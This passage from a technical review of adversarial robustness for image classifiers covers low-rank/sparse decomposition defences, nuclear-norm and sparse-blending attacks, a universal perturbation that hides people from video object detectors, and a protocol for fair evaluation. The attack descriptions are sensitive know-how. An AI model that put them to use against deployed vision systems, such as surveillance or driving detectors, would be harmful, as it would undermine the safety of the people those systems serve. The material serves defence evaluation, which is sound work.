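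They also found that discarding small singular values barely changed the masked CIFAR-10 images, so the low-rank step can't explain much of that version's remaining accuracy. Even without preprocessing, the classifier was moderately robust. They couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it hadn't been trained on adversarial images. Training on damaged images seems to have helped a little. A test of PCP should likewise attack the trained classifier on its own, to separate the effect of training on S from the effect of splitting the image.

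Nuclear norm minimisation took about one second per image, which limited the investigation. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that adversarial training with it would take about ten years of processor time, so they reused their existing attack on that version and didn't try to improve it. A slow defence can look stronger than it is because testing it thoroughly takes so much computation.

### Low-rank perturbations

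Attackers can choose the structure of a perturbation as well as its size. LoRa-PGD, from Savostianova and colleagues, builds low-rank perturbations directly. Liu and colleagues found that attacks with access only to a model's outputs are more efficient when they search only a low-rank subspace.

Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022), in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, limit the nuclear norm of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At each step, their attack takes the matrix of gradients, finds its strongest row and column pattern, and mixes that pattern into the perturbation. Each step adds at most one to the rank. The result resembles a slight blur. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against adversarial training and their own reproduction of ME-Net:

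| Network and defence | Clean | Nuclear norm 1 | Nuclear norm 3 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 81.25% | 44.28% | 3.06% | 49.95% |
| ResNet-18, ME-Net | 93.45% | 29.66% | 4.01% | 4.99% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 87.03% | 40.97% | 2.64% | 53.01% |
| ResNet-50, ME-Net | 92.09% | 47.66% | 17.81% | 9.14% |

The table doesn't support the expectation that a defence which keeps low-rank content will be especially vulnerable to low-rank perturbations. At nuclear norm 1, ME-Net did worse than adversarial training on the smaller network and better on the larger one. Ordinary PGD defeated it on both. The attacks in the table's columns also change the images by different amounts. On another CIFAR-10 network, the nuclear-norm attack's perturbations had an average l2 norm of 1.49 at the smaller budget and 3.54 at the larger, while an l∞ budget of 8/255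 permits at most 1.74.

A perturbation with a small nuclear norm adds little to the objective that PCP minimises if it is placed in L, although one concentrated in a few pixels can add even less if it is placed in S. If the perturbation enters L, a classifier that uses only L receives it, while one that uses only S may not. Discarding L therefore has the best chance of helping against this kind of attack.

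*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) describes an attack that adds the same perturbation to every frame of a video so that an object detector stops finding people and vehicles. The attack penalises the perturbation's nuclear norm, which tends to place the perturbation in the background. Under this attack, the detector Mask R-CNN produced 6% as many boxes as on the clean frames for one set of surveillance videos, and 19% as many for footage of a road junction. When the perturbation was limited to rank one in each colour channel, these figures were 45% and 42%.

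If a defender stacked these frames as columns of one matrix, the fixed perturbation would have rank 1 and would probably join the static background in L. Keeping S would then preserve the moving people and remove the perturbation, while keeping L would do the opposite. Jacob and colleagues didn't test this defence, and their method assumes a stationary camera. An attacker who expected the defence could also vary the perturbation from frame to frame. Jacob and colleagues observed that penalising the l1 norm instead produces patches that follow moving objects, and such patches seem more likely to end up in S.

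### Attacks on the sparse part

LSDAT, which blends the sparse part of one photograph into another, is a more direct threat to sparse-only input. It needs only the classifier's predicted label. If that label is still correct, it takes a larger step towards the other photograph's sparse part. Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank and Sparse Decomposition for Low-Query Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compute the split with GoDec, a faster method that fixes the rank of L and the number of non-zero pixels in S in advance.

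With a single query, the attack changed a ResNet-50's answer on 26% of ImageNet photographs when each pixel value could move by 0.05. Some sparse parts worked on many targets. In a run with a larger, l2 budget, one photograph supplied the sparse part for 46.8% of the 384 successful attacks, and five photographs accounted for 86.7%. In the earlier version of the work, Esmaeili and colleagues also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 73% of images by changing about 4% of the pixel values, with an average of 10 to 20 queries. A rival method needed 500 queries to reach 71.3%.

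If PCP splits the attacked image into the original L and the blended S, a sparse-only classifier receives all of the attacker's changes, while a low-rank-only classifier receives none and the attack fails. But PCP may split the image differently. Running PCP on the attacked images would show how often this happens, and would be a simple first experiment for either defence.

Discarding L is also unlikely to remove the changes made by other attacks that alter few pixels, such as the one in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, because PCP tends to put isolated changes in S.

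LRS-Attack, from *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splits the features inside a substitute network into low-rank and sparse parts, then uses them to guide a perturbation meant to fool other networks too. It uses sparse features in the early layers, low-rank features in the deep layers, and both in between. In tests on ImageNet, Pu and colleagues found that these perturbations transferred better than those of earlier methods, including to defended networks.

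The features aren't pixels, so this result doesn't show whether PCP would put the perturbation in L or S. Both low-rank and sparse structure can evidently help an attacker, and neither reliably indicates harmless content. It is also unclear how well the attack would transfer to a network trained only on sparse parts, because the substitute networks were ordinary image classifiers such as VGG-19 and ViT-B.

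### What a fair test would need

A fair test of sparse-only input would begin with a classifier trained on S, using the same solver, λ and conversion of negative values as the final system. Evaluators would first report its accuracy on clean images, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable under attack but only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10.

The attacker should perturb the original image, with the perturbation budget applied before PCP splits it. The main attack should be PGD with gradients computed through the PCP solver. Evaluators should repeat it from several starting points and with more steps until accuracy stops falling. They can check the gradients by changing a few pixels slightly and comparing the actual change in the sparse component S with the change predicted from the gradients.

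Evaluators can also run an attack that uses only the model's outputs. If it succeeds more often than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. Another warning sign is a single-step attack that beats PGD. When Kazemi and colleagues tested ME-Net on MNIST, one of their networks had 46.18% accuracy under FGSM but 74.88% under PGD. Evaluators should also try a perturbation budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which lets the attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. Any accuracy above guessing then means that the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

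The test should cover several values of λ, including both extremes. When λ is so low that S is the whole image, the results should match those of an undefended network, and when λ is so high that S is empty, accuracy should fall to chance. Any other result at either extreme would point to a programming error. Evaluators should choose the best λ under the adaptive attack, using images outside the test set, because the value that works best against an attacker who does not know about the defence may work poorly against one who does.

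Computing time is no obstacle at this size. Attacking 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of PGD requires three million channel splits. By the earlier scaling estimate, that would take about 23 minutes at 20 decompositions per split, or 11 hours at 600. The actual time would be longer, because small matrices are less efficient than the estimate assumes and the attack must also compute gradients, but the experiment would still be feasible.

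Evaluators should also train the same network on L, on whole images, and on whole images with adversarial training. The comparison with L would show whether discarding the low-rank part is better than keeping it. The comparison with adversarial training matters most for anyone choosing a defence. If evaluators combine adversarial training with PCP, they need to use the strong attack during training as well, or they may repeat what happened with ME-Net.

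For comparison, the best model in Bunzel's 2026 collection reached 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which is less complete, lists 71.1% for a model from 2023 and 66.1% for one from 2021. The models on that list are far larger than a ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues measured 45.0% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under 1,000 steps of PGD. A sparse-only defence built on a ResNet-18 would need to beat roughly 45% under an equally thorough attack.
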